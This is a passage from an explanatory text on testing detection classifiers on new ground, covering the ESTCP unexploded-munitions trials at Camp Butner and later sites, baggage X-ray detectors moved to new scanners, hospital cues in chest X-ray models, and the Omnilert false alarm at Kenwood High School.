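Analysts can then measure an object's size by the sum of its polarizabilities, its symmetry by the similarity of L₂ and L₃, and its decay by how fast L₁ falls. In an invented example, an object with early L₁, L₂ and L₃ values of 8, 3 and 3 has a size of 14 and the symmetry of a shell. If its L₁ falls only to 4 during the recording, the object probably has thick steel walls. A fragment with early values of 5, 3 and 1 has a size of 9 and lacks that symmetry, and its L₁ might fall to 0.5 in the same time.

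The features an analyst can use depend on the instrument. The EM61-Mk2, the standard survey cart, records for only 1.3 milliseconds after its field switches off, which is often too short for differences in wall thickness to appear. Small errors in the cart's position from one pass to the next also make estimates of the individual polarizabilities less accurate. Their sum is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the object's orientation. TEMTADS, an array of 25 transmitters and receivers, stands still over the object and records for 25 milliseconds. The MetalMapper, with three transmitters and seven receivers, recorded for 7.9 milliseconds when stationary.

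### The trial protocol

The US Department of Defense's Environmental Security Technology Certification Program (ESTCP) sponsored a series of field trials from 2007 to 2017. The first site, Camp Sibert in Alabama, had one large type of munition, so size alone was enough to distinguish it from the scrap. For the third trial, in 2010, ESTCP chose Camp Butner in North Carolina, a Second World War training camp where soldiers had fired 37-millimetre projectiles about the same size as the scrap.

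1. **Planting.** A contractor buried 160 inert munitions in an area of 4.4 acres: 110 projectiles of 37 millimetres, 26 of 105 millimetres and 24 M48 fuzes. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation, had chosen the locations, and the analysts did not know them.
2. **Survey.** An operator pulled the EM61-Mk2 across the area in lines half a metre apart. A spot counted if its signal exceeded 5.2 millivolts, the amount expected from a 37-millimetre projectile 30 centimetres down in the least favourable orientation. There were 2,304 such spots.
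3. **Detailed recordings.** Crews returned to these spots with TEMTADS and the MetalMapper.
4. **Excavation.** Another crew dug up nearly every spot and photographed what it found. ESTCP kept the results from the analysts.
5. **Requests for the truth.** Each team could ask what lay at a limited number of spots and train its classifier on the answers. It could take a standard set of 179 spots or choose its own. It could also use recordings of known munitions in a training pit and data from earlier sites.
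6. **Ranking.** The team ranked the remaining spots by how likely they were to hold only scrap and set a stop-digging threshold. Spots with recordings too poor to analyse had to go on the "dig" side.
7. **Scoring.** IDA compared each list with the excavation results. It counted the spots a team had asked about as dug, because a real clean-up would have to dig them up to get the answers.

A list succeeded if it marked every munition for digging and avoided at least 30% of the unnecessary digs. IDA scored 54 lists from eight teams, but the teams submitted 22 of them after ESTCP had released the results, so only 32 were blind.

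### Results at Camp Butner

The crew found munitions at 171 spots. Besides the 160 planted items, there were 11 old 37-millimetre projectiles, seven of which could still have exploded. The other four were empty, but ESTCP counted them as munitions because they looked dangerous. Nearly everything else the crew found was debris from exploded munitions, along with some wrenches, pieces of fencing and similar objects. They found no metal at 39 spots.

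This table gives a selection of the blind results, at the thresholds the analysts chose in advance:

| Team | Instrument | Munitions missed (of 171) | Unnecessary digs spared (of 2,120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Research | EM61-Mk2 | 2 | 510 (24%) |
| SAIC, first analyst | TEMTADS | 7 | 1,601 (76%) |
| SAIC, second analyst | TEMTADS | 3 | 878 (41%) |
| Sky Research | MetalMapper | 4 | 1,983 (94%) |
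| Sky Research | TEMTADS | 0 | 1,941 (92%) |
| Dartmouth College | MetalMapper | 0 | 1,946 (92%) |
| Dartmouth College | TEMTADS | 0 | 2,004 (95%) |

Sky's three results show that the instrument made a large difference. When Sky ranked the same recordings with a statistical classifier, with library matching, and with library matching plus a human expert, the three curves were similar, so the choice of classification algorithm made little difference.

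Dartmouth was the only team whose physical model did not assume a dipole, and Cazares and colleagues credit the team's results to that model. The evidence for this is weak, since Sky did almost as well on the TEMTADS recordings with a dipole model. On the MetalMapper recordings, Dartmouth missed no munitions and Sky missed four, a difference that could be due to chance.

SAIC's two analysts produced very similar rankings from the same recordings but chose different points at which to stop digging. The bolder analyst avoided 723 more unnecessary digs but left four more munitions in the ground. Cazares and colleagues attribute the difference to the analysts' temperaments. A trial like this tests the analyst's judgement as well as the software.

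Even if a team finds all 171 munitions, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from 0 to about 2%. The true range is a little wider, because some of the 171 were in the team's own training set and counted as found. For the 11 munitions that nobody had planted, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 28% on the miss rate.

The planted items also raised the base rate of munitions among the excavated spots from 0.5% to 7.5%. On Dartmouth's best list, about 60% of the digs would have produced a munition. With only the 11 old projectiles in the ground and the same number of unnecessary digs, about 9% would have, which is still far better than the 0.5% from digging everywhere.

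### Reasons for the misses

Poor recordings explain many of the errors. All four munitions that Sky missed with the MetalMapper were 37-millimetre projectiles, the smallest type of projectile at the site. The trial used two MetalMapper units, and the older one had more electrical noise. Sky's later analysis of each unit's recordings showed that, with the best possible threshold, it could have found every munition while avoiding 99% of unnecessary digs with the newer unit, but only 63% with the older one. Noise may not explain the whole gap, because the two units may not have covered equally difficult objects.

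Some teams dismissed munitions before seeing good data. ESTCP had hoped to save money by letting teams request detailed recordings only where the survey data seemed inadequate. SAIC requested TEMTADS recordings for 86% of spots and missed 10 munitions. The same kind of analysis missed three when recordings were available for every spot. SAIC found that it had classified some of the 10 munitions as scrap from the survey data alone, so it never requested the recordings that would have corrected the mistake.

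A badly placed threshold can also cause missed munitions. Sky missed 19 of 171 munitions when it used the MetalMapper as a moving survey instrument. With the same ranking and a more cautious threshold, it would have found all 171 and still avoided 34% of unnecessary digs.

The munitions at Butner included unexpected variants, but no wholly unexpected type. The 37-millimetre projectiles in the training pit and the calibration strip had driving bands, rings that grip the inside of the gun barrel. Some in the test area had no bands, and their polarizabilities were visibly different. The old projectiles included a third variant, slightly different in size and shape. These variants may have caused some of the misses by teams that relied on existing libraries, though Cazares and colleagues do not trace individual misses to them.

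Overlapping objects probably caused few of the errors at Butner, because the planners avoided them by placing each 37-millimetre projectile at least 2.4 metres from other detected metal, and the larger items even further away. At the previous site, Camp San Luis Obispo in California, several objects within the sensor's view had often caused errors. The spacing at Butner could also explain why it made little difference there whether SAIC's software assumed one object per spot or several. Cazares and colleagues recommended random locations for later trials.

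### Munitions missing from the library

A classifier that only matches objects against a library will rank an unfamiliar munition as scrap, however clear the recording. Analysts try to prevent this by plotting the features of all the objects at a site and looking for clusters that match nothing in the library. Scrap is irregular in shape, so a tight cluster of nearly identical objects is suspicious. The analyst asks what a few of the objects in the cluster are. If they are munitions, the analyst adds the type to the library and moves the rest of the cluster to the dig list.

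By choosing their own training spots, some teams at Butner learned about the projectiles that lacked driving bands. This also used excavations more efficiently than a fixed training area did. The standard training set had 179 spots, of which only six held munitions. The sets that teams chose averaged 108 spots, and about a fifth of those held munitions.

The method works best when there are several munitions of the same type. A single shell of an unknown type forms no cluster, so an analyst who samples groups could easily miss it. Its size, shape and decay help only if the analyst digs up munition-like objects that match nothing in the library.

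Analysts use the "cannot analyse" category when the signal is weak, the position is uncertain or the model fits badly. Some teams at Butner applied a numerical limit to the fit, and others judged it by eye. Beran and colleagues report that newer sensors and careful fieldwork usually keep this category below 1% of the total. The category doesn't catch an unfamiliar munition that produces a clean recording and a good fit, because the physical model can describe objects that aren't in the library.

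Analysts can also learn from the digging. In a "second pass", a team receives the dig results for the spots it classified as likely munitions, retrains its classifier and re-ranks the spots it had planned to leave alone. It can add spots to its dig list but cannot remove any. SAIC missed 13 munitions with its first list from the MetalMapper recordings and seven with its second.

### Secretly buried test items

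In a real clean-up, the crew doesn't dig up objects classified as scrap, so nobody discovers which munitions the classifier missed. As a partial check, overseers bury inert munitions in secret locations and, before the digging starts, see whether the analyst's list marks them as likely munitions. In its first list, SAIC classified all 26 of the planted 105-millimetre projectiles as likely munitions, but only 22 of the 24 fuzes and 88 of the 110 smaller projectiles. Cazares and colleagues point out that overseers could have rejected SAIC's threshold on this evidence alone.

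Blind trials test the whole process, including the survey. When Geometrics and Sky surveyed Butner with a moving MetalMapper, two 37-millimetre projectiles buried 30 centimetres deep produced signals below the detection threshold. If this had been the only survey, no classifier would have received data on them, and a score based only on detected objects would have left them out.

How much the check proves depends on the number of items. If a process misses a fraction m of munitions and its errors are independent, it finds all of k test items with probability

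(1 − m)^k

A process that misses 5% of munitions would pass a 20-item check about 36% of the time, but a 160-item check only about 0.03% of the time. Cazares and colleagues expect real projects to use far fewer items than the trial did.

They also suggest telling analysts which test items they missed and letting them revise the list until it includes every item. This improves the list, but the same items can no longer test it because the missed ones have become training examples. To test the revised list, the overseers would need a second set of items that the analysts have not been told about.

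Test items resemble the munitions expected at a site. At Butner, ESTCP chose them based on historical records and a trial dig. If soldiers had also fired a type that the records omit, the classifier could pass the test and still miss every munition of that type. Conformal prediction has the same weakness when its calibration hazards no longer represent the hazards encountered in use.

### When a good ROC curve misleads

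IDA drew a curve for each list, similar to a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with munitions found on one axis and unnecessary digs on the other. The area under an ROC curve (AUROC) is a poor measure of how many digs a list saves when every munition must be found. Suppose a list ranks 170 of the 171 munitions ahead of all the scrap and the last one behind all of it. Its AUROC is 0.994, but the crew has to dig up everything on the list to find that last munition. A second list that mixes half the scrap randomly with the munitions and ranks the other half behind them has an AUROC of only 0.75, but it lets the crew skip 1,060 unnecessary digs without leaving a munition behind.

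At Butner, Sky and CH2M HILL, a commercial company whose analyst Sky had trained, used library matching on the same MetalMapper recordings and produced curves of nearly the same shape. But at the threshold that would have found every munition, CH2M HILL's list would have avoided 1,135 unnecessary digs and Sky's only 14. A few munitions near the wrong end of a list can cause a gap this large, so the result could easily change if the trial were repeated.

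Results can also mislead when the threshold is chosen in hindsight. ESTCP counted an analysis as successful if some threshold would have found every munition and spared 30% of the unnecessary digs, even if the analyst had chosen a different threshold and missed munitions. That is a fair way to judge a ranking, but a clean-up crew has to stop digging without knowing where the last munition falls in the ranking. *Live-Site UXO Classification Demonstrations* (Cazares, Ayers and Tuley, 2017) plots the results of the whole programme in one chart. Open symbols mark the lists that missed munitions, and they show the best result possible in hindsight. Readers who overlook this will credit the analysts with savings they did not achieve safely.

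### Later sites

By 2017, IDA had scored 538 lists from 22 organisations across 19 trials. In their summary, Cazares and colleagues write that by 2011 most organisations at most sites could find every munition while rejecting more than 70% of the scrap, even though the later trials typically involved smaller munitions. They attribute the improvement to better instruments, software and quality control.

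At Pole Mountain in 2011, the analysis that Beran and colleagues describe found all 160 munitions with only 153 unnecessary digs. It would have left 93% of the harmless objects, 2,057 in all, in the ground. Beran and colleagues call this an easy site, with little interference from the soil. Some of the 160 munitions were standard pieces of pipe used as stand-ins.

The trial at Camp Beale in California, also in 2011, was harder. According to SERDP-ESTCP, the website that ESTCP shares with a related research programme, trees on the partly wooded slope interfered with satellite positioning, and the munitions ranged from 37 to 105 millimetres. The website reports that three portable instruments still made it possible to find every munition and reject more than 80% of the scrap.

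Results at some sites supported only narrower claims. At Fort Ord in California, ESTCP set out to test the method on both large munitions, such as 155-millimetre projectiles buried up to two feet deep, and small ones, such as 40-millimetre projectiles, in ground with a medium to high density of metal. The 2017 summary reports success there only with large, shallow munitions. At the Massachusetts Military Reservation, it reports success with large munitions that still contained explosive.

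Results from one site are weak evidence about another with different munitions or ground. The whole process depends on an assumption about the smallest munition and how deep it lies. A survey with a threshold based on a 37-millimetre projectile at 30 centimetres may miss a 20-millimetre round, or a 37-millimetre projectile at 60 centimetres. Iron-rich soil raises the background noise, making weak signals harder to detect.

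Other sites can also be more crowded than Butner. ITRC's *Case Studies*, from a coalition of US state regulators, describes a later study on seven acres of the former Camp San Luis Obispo. A survey there marked more than 16,000 spots by signal strength, over four times as many per acre as at Butner. The survey method could explain part of the difference, but signals from objects that close together will overlap much more often than those from Butner's carefully spaced test items did.

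Developers have kept testing at new sites for this reason. *Continued Discrimination Demonstration Using Advanced EMI Models at Live UXO Sites* (Shubitidze, 2018) covers 11 of them, from New Hampshire to Guam. The tests used the same family of non-dipole models that Dartmouth had used at Butner. The work included checking data quality on site and finding a threshold that would reduce the risk of leaving a munition behind.

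### Trials under water

The Department of Defense has since turned to munitions on the seabed. In *Receiver-Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves to Assess Advanced Detection and Classification Technology* (2021), Cazares and Bartel explained why the protocol is hard to apply there. One system they describe, the Multi-Sensor Towbody developed by the University of Washington, records with sonar while a boat tows it over the seabed.

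The main loss in underwater trials is excavation. Digging up every detected object would take too much money and diving time, so the scorers assume that the only munitions in the area are those that divers put there. A real shell from an old exercise therefore counts as a false alarm if the system detects it and doesn't affect the score if the system misses it. Land trials have a milder version of this problem, since crews dig only where an instrument has detected something. But Cazares and Bartel note that several instruments covered each land site, which makes it likely that at least one detected each munition.

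Waves, currents or a ship's anchor may also move test items between the time when divers record their positions and the time when the sonar passes. Organisers can shorten that interval or put tracking devices in the items. They can also record the positions before and after the sonar survey, but then they have to discard any item that moved, which shrinks an already small sample. Positions are also less precise under water than on land, so a detection counts if it falls within a generous radius R of a test item. The items must lie at least 2R apart so that scorers can tell which one the system detected. As at Butner, the trial therefore includes no closely spaced munitions.

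One trial of the sonar system on a prepared site used nine munitions and six harmless objects. Even if a system found all nine munitions, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would extend to about 34%. Organisers tend to hold trials in calm seasons, and Cazares and Bartel concede that the results may not hold at other times of year. They consider this acceptable because a clean-up crew, unlike a navy in wartime, can wait for good weather.

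## Tests on new scanners, new hospitals and unseen items

Each field trial on a former firing range tested the classifiers on new ground. Researchers who work with baggage X-rays or medical scans can run a similar test on stored images by training a classifier on images from one scanner or hospital and testing it on images from another. Medical researchers call this external validation.

### Equipment, categories and individual objects

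A new checkpoint usually has both a different scanner and different objects in the bags. To find out which of the two causes a loss, researchers need four results. In this invented example, the figures are the share of prohibited items that a classifier detects:

| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Categories used in training | 95% | 88% |
| Categories withheld from training | 60% | 40% |

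The new scanner alone lowers the classifier's score by 7 percentage points, and the new categories alone lower it by 35. Together they lower it by 55, from 95% to 40%, which is 13 points more than the sum of the separate drops. A tester who had only the 95% and 40% figures would not know whether to collect images from the new scanner or images of the new items. If people at the second site pack their bags more tightly, the classifier may do worse there even with an identical scanner, so the cleanest comparison is to pass the same bags through both machines.

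A test can also use new objects from a familiar category, which is easier than a new category but harder than the same objects in new bags. Liang, Sigman and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening*, built a detector for the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Their 3,366 images of blunt weapons included only ten different weapons. They kept both views of a bag in the same part of the data but describe no such rule for the weapons, so most of the weapons in the test images had probably appeared in training. The average precision of 0.98 for blunt weapons shows that the detector could find those weapons in other bags, but it is weaker evidence that the detector could find blunt weapons it had not seen.

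### How a dual-energy image shows material

A baggage scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam gets through the bag. If I₀ is the intensity that enters and I the intensity that comes out, the attenuation at beam energy E is

A(E) = −ln(I / I₀) = Σ_i μ_i(E) t_i

where t_i is the thickness of each object in the beam's path and μ_i(E) depends on its material. One measurement cannot distinguish a thick piece of plastic from a thin piece of metal. A dual-energy scanner therefore measures at a low and a high energy and compares the two. For a single material, the thickness cancels out of the ratio A(low)/A(high), which leaves a number that depends on the material.

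The scanner's software turns this information into colours. On the Rapiscan machine that Liang and colleagues used, metals appear blue, organic materials appear orange, and anything in between appears green.

Overlapping objects change the colour in an X-ray image because their attenuations add up. Suppose a plastic lunchbox has attenuations of 1.0 and 0.8 at the two energies, a ratio of 1.25, and a thin steel lid has 1.0 and 0.5, a ratio of 2. Where they overlap, the totals are 2.0 and 1.3, and the ratio is 1.54. The scanner gives that area the colour of a material that neither object contains. The object in front keeps its normal appearance in a photograph but, as Wang, Tao and colleagues (2024) point out in *PAD-F*, an object's colour and opacity in an X-ray image depend on whatever else lies in the beam's path.

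A second view from another angle helps because objects that overlap in one view may be separate in the other. The Rapiscan machine takes two views at nearly right angles. When Liang and colleagues counted an item as found if the detector found it in either view, mean average precision (mAP), averaged over the item classes, rose from 0.92 to 0.98. They used the same detector and still counted the false alarms from both views against it.

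Scanner manufacturers use different colour schemes, beam energies, geometries and resolutions. Liang and colleagues trained on the coloured images instead of the raw measurements, partly because their network had already learned from colour photographs. This reduces the number of training images needed, but it probably makes the detector more dependent on one manufacturer's colours.

### Durham University's transfer test

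In *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues trained three types of detector on each of two image sets and tested them on both. One set, Dbf3, contains images of staged airline cabin bags from a Smiths Detection scanner. The other, SIXray10, contains images of bags from a metro system with a Nuctech scanner.

The fairest comparison keeps the test images the same and changes the training images. These are the mAP scores for the two classes that both sets contain, firearms and knives:

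| Detector | SIXray10 images, trained on SIXray10 | SIXray10 images, trained on Dbf3 | Dbf3 images, trained on Dbf3 | Dbf3 images, trained on SIXray10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| RetinaNet | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The losses are small, and Faster R-CNN even did better on Dbf3 after training on the other set. However, the detectors trained on Dbf3 also had to recognise gun parts as a third class, which gave them an extra way to be wrong, so this gain doesn't show that the other set's images are better for training. The scanner, the type of traveller and the individual weapons all changed together, so the losses can't be attributed to any one of them.

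Results were worse on a third set of images. Gaus and colleagues made 200 images of bags with real prohibited items and 200 with harmless L-shaped metal objects that look like firearms on an X-ray. They intended the set to test false alarms, but because they used a third scanner, from Gilardoni, the images of real items also test transfer to a new scanner. Faster R-CNN had missed almost nothing on images from the scanner it was trained on. On the Gilardoni images, it missed 19% of the prohibited items after training on Dbf3 and 36.5% after training on SIXray10.

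These rates look much worse than the mAP results, perhaps because average precision depends on the order of the confidence scores, while a miss rate depends on a fixed threshold. A new scanner that lowers all the confidence scores equally would raise the miss rate and leave the average precision unchanged. The Gilardoni bags may also have been harder.

False alarms on the look-alikes ranged from 5% to 21%, depending on the detector and its training. Gaus and colleagues present the 5% as promising in their abstract, but the detector that achieved it missed 59.5% of the real items. These rates don't estimate false alarms in ordinary use, because few bags contain an object made to resemble a gun.

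### Three scanners and ten kinds of object

*Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten detectors on six public datasets. One of these, EDS, was built to test how detectors perform when the scanner changes. It contains 14,219 images of bags packed with ten kinds of everyday object, such as laptops, umbrellas and bottles, taken on three machines that differed in specifications and wear. Detectors must be trained on images from one machine and tested on images from another.

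The table gives mAP50, which counts a detection as correct if the predicted and true boxes share at least half of their combined area. YOLOv8 is a fast, widely used detector, and Co-DETR is a larger one based on transformers.

| Test scanner | Training scanner | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.454 | 0.572 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.587 | 0.692 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.482 | 0.557 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.590 | 0.701 |
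| 3 | 1 | 0.555 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.619 | 0.702 |

Cani and colleagues give no result for a detector trained and tested on the same machine, so the loss in performance from changing scanners is unknown. But the choice of training scanner matters. On images from scanner 1, YOLOv8 scored 0.13 higher after training on scanner 3 than after training on scanner 2.

Differences in object size may be part of the explanation. Objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels make up 73% of the objects in images from scanner 1, 29% from scanner 2 and 54% from scanner 3. Scanner 3, which falls in the middle, was the better training source for both of the others. If size is the main cause, rescaling the images might recover much of the lost performance with little effort.

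Co-DETR did best in all six tests, and Cani and colleagues conclude that transformers handle a change of scanner better. Its average lead over YOLOv8 was 0.11 on EDS but only about 0.01 on the other five datasets, so it seems to have a specific advantage when the scanner changes. However, DINO, a transformer detector with the same underlying image network, averaged 0.560, hardly better than YOLOv8's 0.547, so the advantage may come from how Co-DETR's developers trained it. Co-DETR took 187 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.5 for YOLOv8. Three add-on modules designed for X-ray images lowered YOLOv8's average to between 0.416 and 0.446.

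Larger changes between datasets can cause much lower scores. *STING-BEE* (2025) presents a vision-language assistant for baggage inspection. Its developers trained it on one dataset and tested how well it named the items in images from two others, using only the categories that the datasets shared. Its mAP was 30.1 out of 100, the highest of the models they compared. The task had more categories than Durham's, so the scores are not directly comparable.

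### Adapting to the new scanner

A developer who has unlabelled images from the new scanner can use them in training. *ALDI-ray* (2025) combines two ways of doing this. One trains the network to produce similar features for images from both scanners, and the other trains it on its own predictions for the new images. On EDS, this did better than training on the old scanner alone. The operator must collect the new images before the classifier goes into service, which is usually possible. But few of these images will contain weapons, and training could reinforce the network's mistakes on those that do.

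In *CRaFT-XDet*, Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) aim to prepare a detector for new scanners without any images from them. Their training method penalises features whose link to the correct label varies between environments, and they give a theorem that the result approaches a detector unaffected by scanner and background. Their training images have no scanner labels, so they group the images by background and treat each group as if it came from a different scanner. Grouping bags by their contents does not guarantee that the groups differ as scanners do. The theorem also assumes that the environments differ only in background, and its result holds only in the limit of infinitely many environments.

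Hossain and colleagues report strong results on two other datasets, OPIXray and HiXray, after training on SIXray. The HiXray result cannot show how well a detector recognises the same kinds of item on a new machine, because HiXray and SIXray have no categories in common. SIXray's categories are guns, knives, wrenches, pliers and scissors, while HiXray's include laptops, phones, water and portable chargers.

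### Categories withheld from training

Lists of prohibited items change, and collecting labelled X-rays of each new item is slow. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary X-ray Prohibited Item Detection via Fine-tuning CLIP*, built a detector that accepts a new category as a written name. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text to give a picture and its description similar lists of numbers. The detector works as follows:

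1. It proposes regions of the X-ray image that may contain an object.
2. It converts each region into a list of numbers of the kind that CLIP produces for text.
3. It calculates how similar the region is to the name of each category.
4. It converts the similarities into shares with the softmax function.

To add a category, the operator adds its name to the list. Lin and colleagues tested this by withholding the labels of some categories during training. The scores are AP50, which is average precision under the same overlap rule as mAP50, on a scale of 100:

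| Dataset | Categories with training labels | AP50 | Withheld categories | AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXray | 11 | 85.9 | 4 | 21.0 |
| PIDray | 9 | 33.7 | 3 | 27.8 |

On PIXray, the average score for withheld categories was 21.0, about a quarter of the score for the others. This improves on an earlier method's 5.8, but it is still far too low for a checkpoint to rely on. Scores for individual withheld categories ranged from 6.4 to 46.2.

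The detector also did badly on the familiar categories in PIDray, which left less room for its score to fall on new ones, so the smaller gap there doesn't mean that it coped better with them. In the comparison by Cani and colleagues, YOLOv8 reached almost 90 on PIDray after ordinary training on all 12 categories.

Lin and colleagues also trained the detector on SIXray and tested it on the other two datasets, where it scored 14.1 and 15.2. These tests changed the images and added categories at the same time, so they don't show how much of the loss each change caused.

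Even a perfect score would cover only items that somebody has named. The withheld categories were also common objects, such as scissors and wrenches, which CLIP had probably learned from ordinary photographs. A weapon of a new design might be missing from both the list of names and CLIP's training photographs.

An alert that mislabels a threat is still useful to a screening officer, so a test of new categories could also count how often the detector gives a withheld item any threat label. Gaus and colleagues scored their Gilardoni images this way, though with familiar categories.

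### Listing threats or modelling normal bags

A classifier could instead learn what harmless bags look like and flag anything that looks different. One common design compresses an image to a short summary and rebuilds it. After training on harmless bags, the network should rebuild ordinary contents well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original and the rebuilt image serves as the score. Training requires no examples of weapons, and images of harmless bags are plentiful.

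The anomaly score measures how unfamiliar a bag looks, not how dangerous it is, so a change of scanner could make every bag look abnormal. A detector trained on a list of target items also performs worse on a new scanner, but it has at least learned something about how those items differ from other objects.

It is also hard to be sure that the training bags are harmless. SIXray contains over a million images, and its creators labelled 8,929 of them as showing prohibited items. Cani and colleagues describe a later version whose creators found prohibited items in another 2,578 images that had been labelled harmless. The original labels had missed more than a fifth of the images now known to show prohibited items. A network trained on the supposedly harmless images would have learned to treat some prohibited items as normal.

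Public test data for anomaly detection are limited. COMPASS-XP, the anomaly detection dataset in the survey by Cani and colleagues, has 1,901 images covering 369 kinds of object, and the objects overlap little. Good results on such images would be weak evidence of performance on a full suitcase. Anomaly detection can run alongside detection of listed items, with alerts for listed items leading straight to a search and alerts for unfamiliar contents leading to a second look at the image.

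### Test images in screeners' normal work

Threat image projection measures how well human screeners detect weapons during ordinary shifts. The software occasionally inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags the weapon, the software displays a notice that it was a test image. Otherwise, the software records a miss. The method serves the same purpose as secretly burying test munitions on a range, but it costs much less per test, so a checkpoint can collect thousands of results.

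In principle, the same images could monitor an algorithm if the software inserts them before the algorithm analyses the bag. Liang, Gaus, Cani, Lin and their colleagues all report accuracy on stored images and describe no such monitoring of an algorithm in service. Liang and colleagues say the TSA also tested prototype scanners with the detector built in, but they give no results.

Inserting realistic images is difficult. Wang and colleagues, who add images of rare items to training data, found that simple cutting and pasting leaves abrupt edges and ignores the effect of overlap. They smooth the edges by adjusting the pasted item to its surroundings. A more physically accurate method would add the weapon's attenuation to the bag's separately at each energy, following the equation above, and then apply the scanner's colours. An officer may not notice small faults in an inserted image, but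 an algorithm could learn to detect them instead of the weapon, especially if its developers trained it on images made the same way.

When an algorithm marks suspicious items on the screen, the officer's results on projected images measure the combined performance of the officer and the algorithm. To assess the officer alone, the software would have to hide the algorithm's marks on some test images. As with buried test munitions, a high detection rate gives little information about how well a type of weapon missing from the library would be detected.

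### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed that a network can do well on medical images by recognising where they come from. Their paper, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

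About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could therefore score well by identifying the hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues found that networks could do this with more than 99.9% accuracy, and that ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of about 0.86 for pneumonia. One possible cue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right.

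They then varied the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, accuracy on new images from the same two hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This experiment supports the explanation better than the first comparison does because it directly changed how useful the hospital cue was. It also shows that the 0.931 overstated how well the classifier detected pneumonia. Part of that score came from telling the hospitals apart, which does not help patients, and losing that advantage caused part of the fall to 0.815.

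Such cues could also affect classifiers that separate malignant from benign growths, for example if a cancer centre supplied most of the malignant cases and a general clinic most of the benign ones. They may be one reason why models in the tumour experiment by Miller and colleagues were equally accurate at familiar hospitals but differed so much at a new one. A developer can check for them by calculating accuracy separately for each hospital, since a hospital cue doesn't help a classifier rank patients from the same hospital.

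### Sensitivity at a fixed threshold

A hospital that adopts a cancer classifier needs to know its sensitivity, the share of cancers it detects, at the threshold the hospital will use. AUROC does not measure this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the hospital's scanner lowers every score equally, AUROC stays the same but sensitivity can fall. Choosing a new threshold on local images would restore the sensitivity in that case, but a classifier that had learned the wrong features would need retraining.

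External validation also needs many patients. To reliably detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% at one hospital to 85% at another, researchers need nearly 700 cancers at each. If six in every thousand people screened have cancer, that means screening more than 100,000 people per hospital. Researchers can reduce this number by including a higher proportion of patients with cancer, but they then have to correct the predictive values for the true base rate, and the selected cancers may be easier to detect than those in ordinary screening.

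### Missed cancers and missed weapons

Hospitals can eventually learn about many of the cancers that a classifier misses. An overlooked cancer may cause symptoms or appear on a later scan, and a biopsy shows whether a suspicious growth is malignant. The information is incomplete because doctors rarely biopsy patients whose scans look normal, and some patients move away before anyone finds the cancer. Follow-up over several years still gives a usable estimate of the miss rate.

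Liang and colleagues report that staff at American airport checkpoints found 4,239 firearms in carry-on bags in 2018. Nobody can count the firearms they missed, so a low number of known misses could mean either good detection or poor records. Staged tests let testers count misses, but only for the items they choose.

Tumours do not adapt to scanners, so if a hospital's patients, scanners and procedures stay the same, last year's sensitivity is a reasonable forecast for this year. But people who want to get a weapon into an airport or a school can change their behaviour in response to the equipment. Even an accurate miss rate from last year applies to the weapons that people tried to bring in then, so operators have to keep testing with new items even when the scanner has not changed.

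## Records of deployed weapon detectors and automated vehicles

Records of deployed systems include alert counts, accident investigations, recall filings and lawsuits. Most of these records exist because something went wrong, but the failures occurred at different points. In some cases, no sensor captured the hazard. In others, the classifier received the signal and mislabelled it, or the software recognised the object but treated it as safe to pass. Some failures occurred because people had the right information and mishandled it.

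### The alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police officers with drawn guns detained four students outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert's gun-detection software had flagged one of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, as possibly armed. He had been holding a bag of crisps. The software searches images from the school system's 9,500 cameras and sends those that show possible guns to people for review. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education published an investigation a month later, which The Baltimore Banner quotes at length.

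Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), but the dispatch time comes from the students' lawsuit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 7:04 p.m. | The software flags an image of Allen. Omnilert's monitoring team decides that it resembles a held gun and forwards it. |
| 7:04 | The alert goes out. Five people in the school system and ten in the county police receive it. |
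| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours. |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers. |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives. |

The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the text message announcing a cancellation. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation message only after the police had cleared the school grounds. Under the school system's procedure, principals receive alerts for awareness only, so she had no decision to make.

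The rule for human review given earlier assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. At Kenwood, Omnilert's staff confirmed the alert, and the safety officials correctly cancelled it in about two minutes. The cancellation did not prevent the police response because the principal, one of its 15 recipients, had not read it and acted on the alert.

The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts and having all recipients use Omnilert's app so they see the same display. Investigators had heard that administrators received in-person training before the system went live, but the school system had no attendance logs to confirm it. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also warned that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

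### Conflicting explanations for the false alarm

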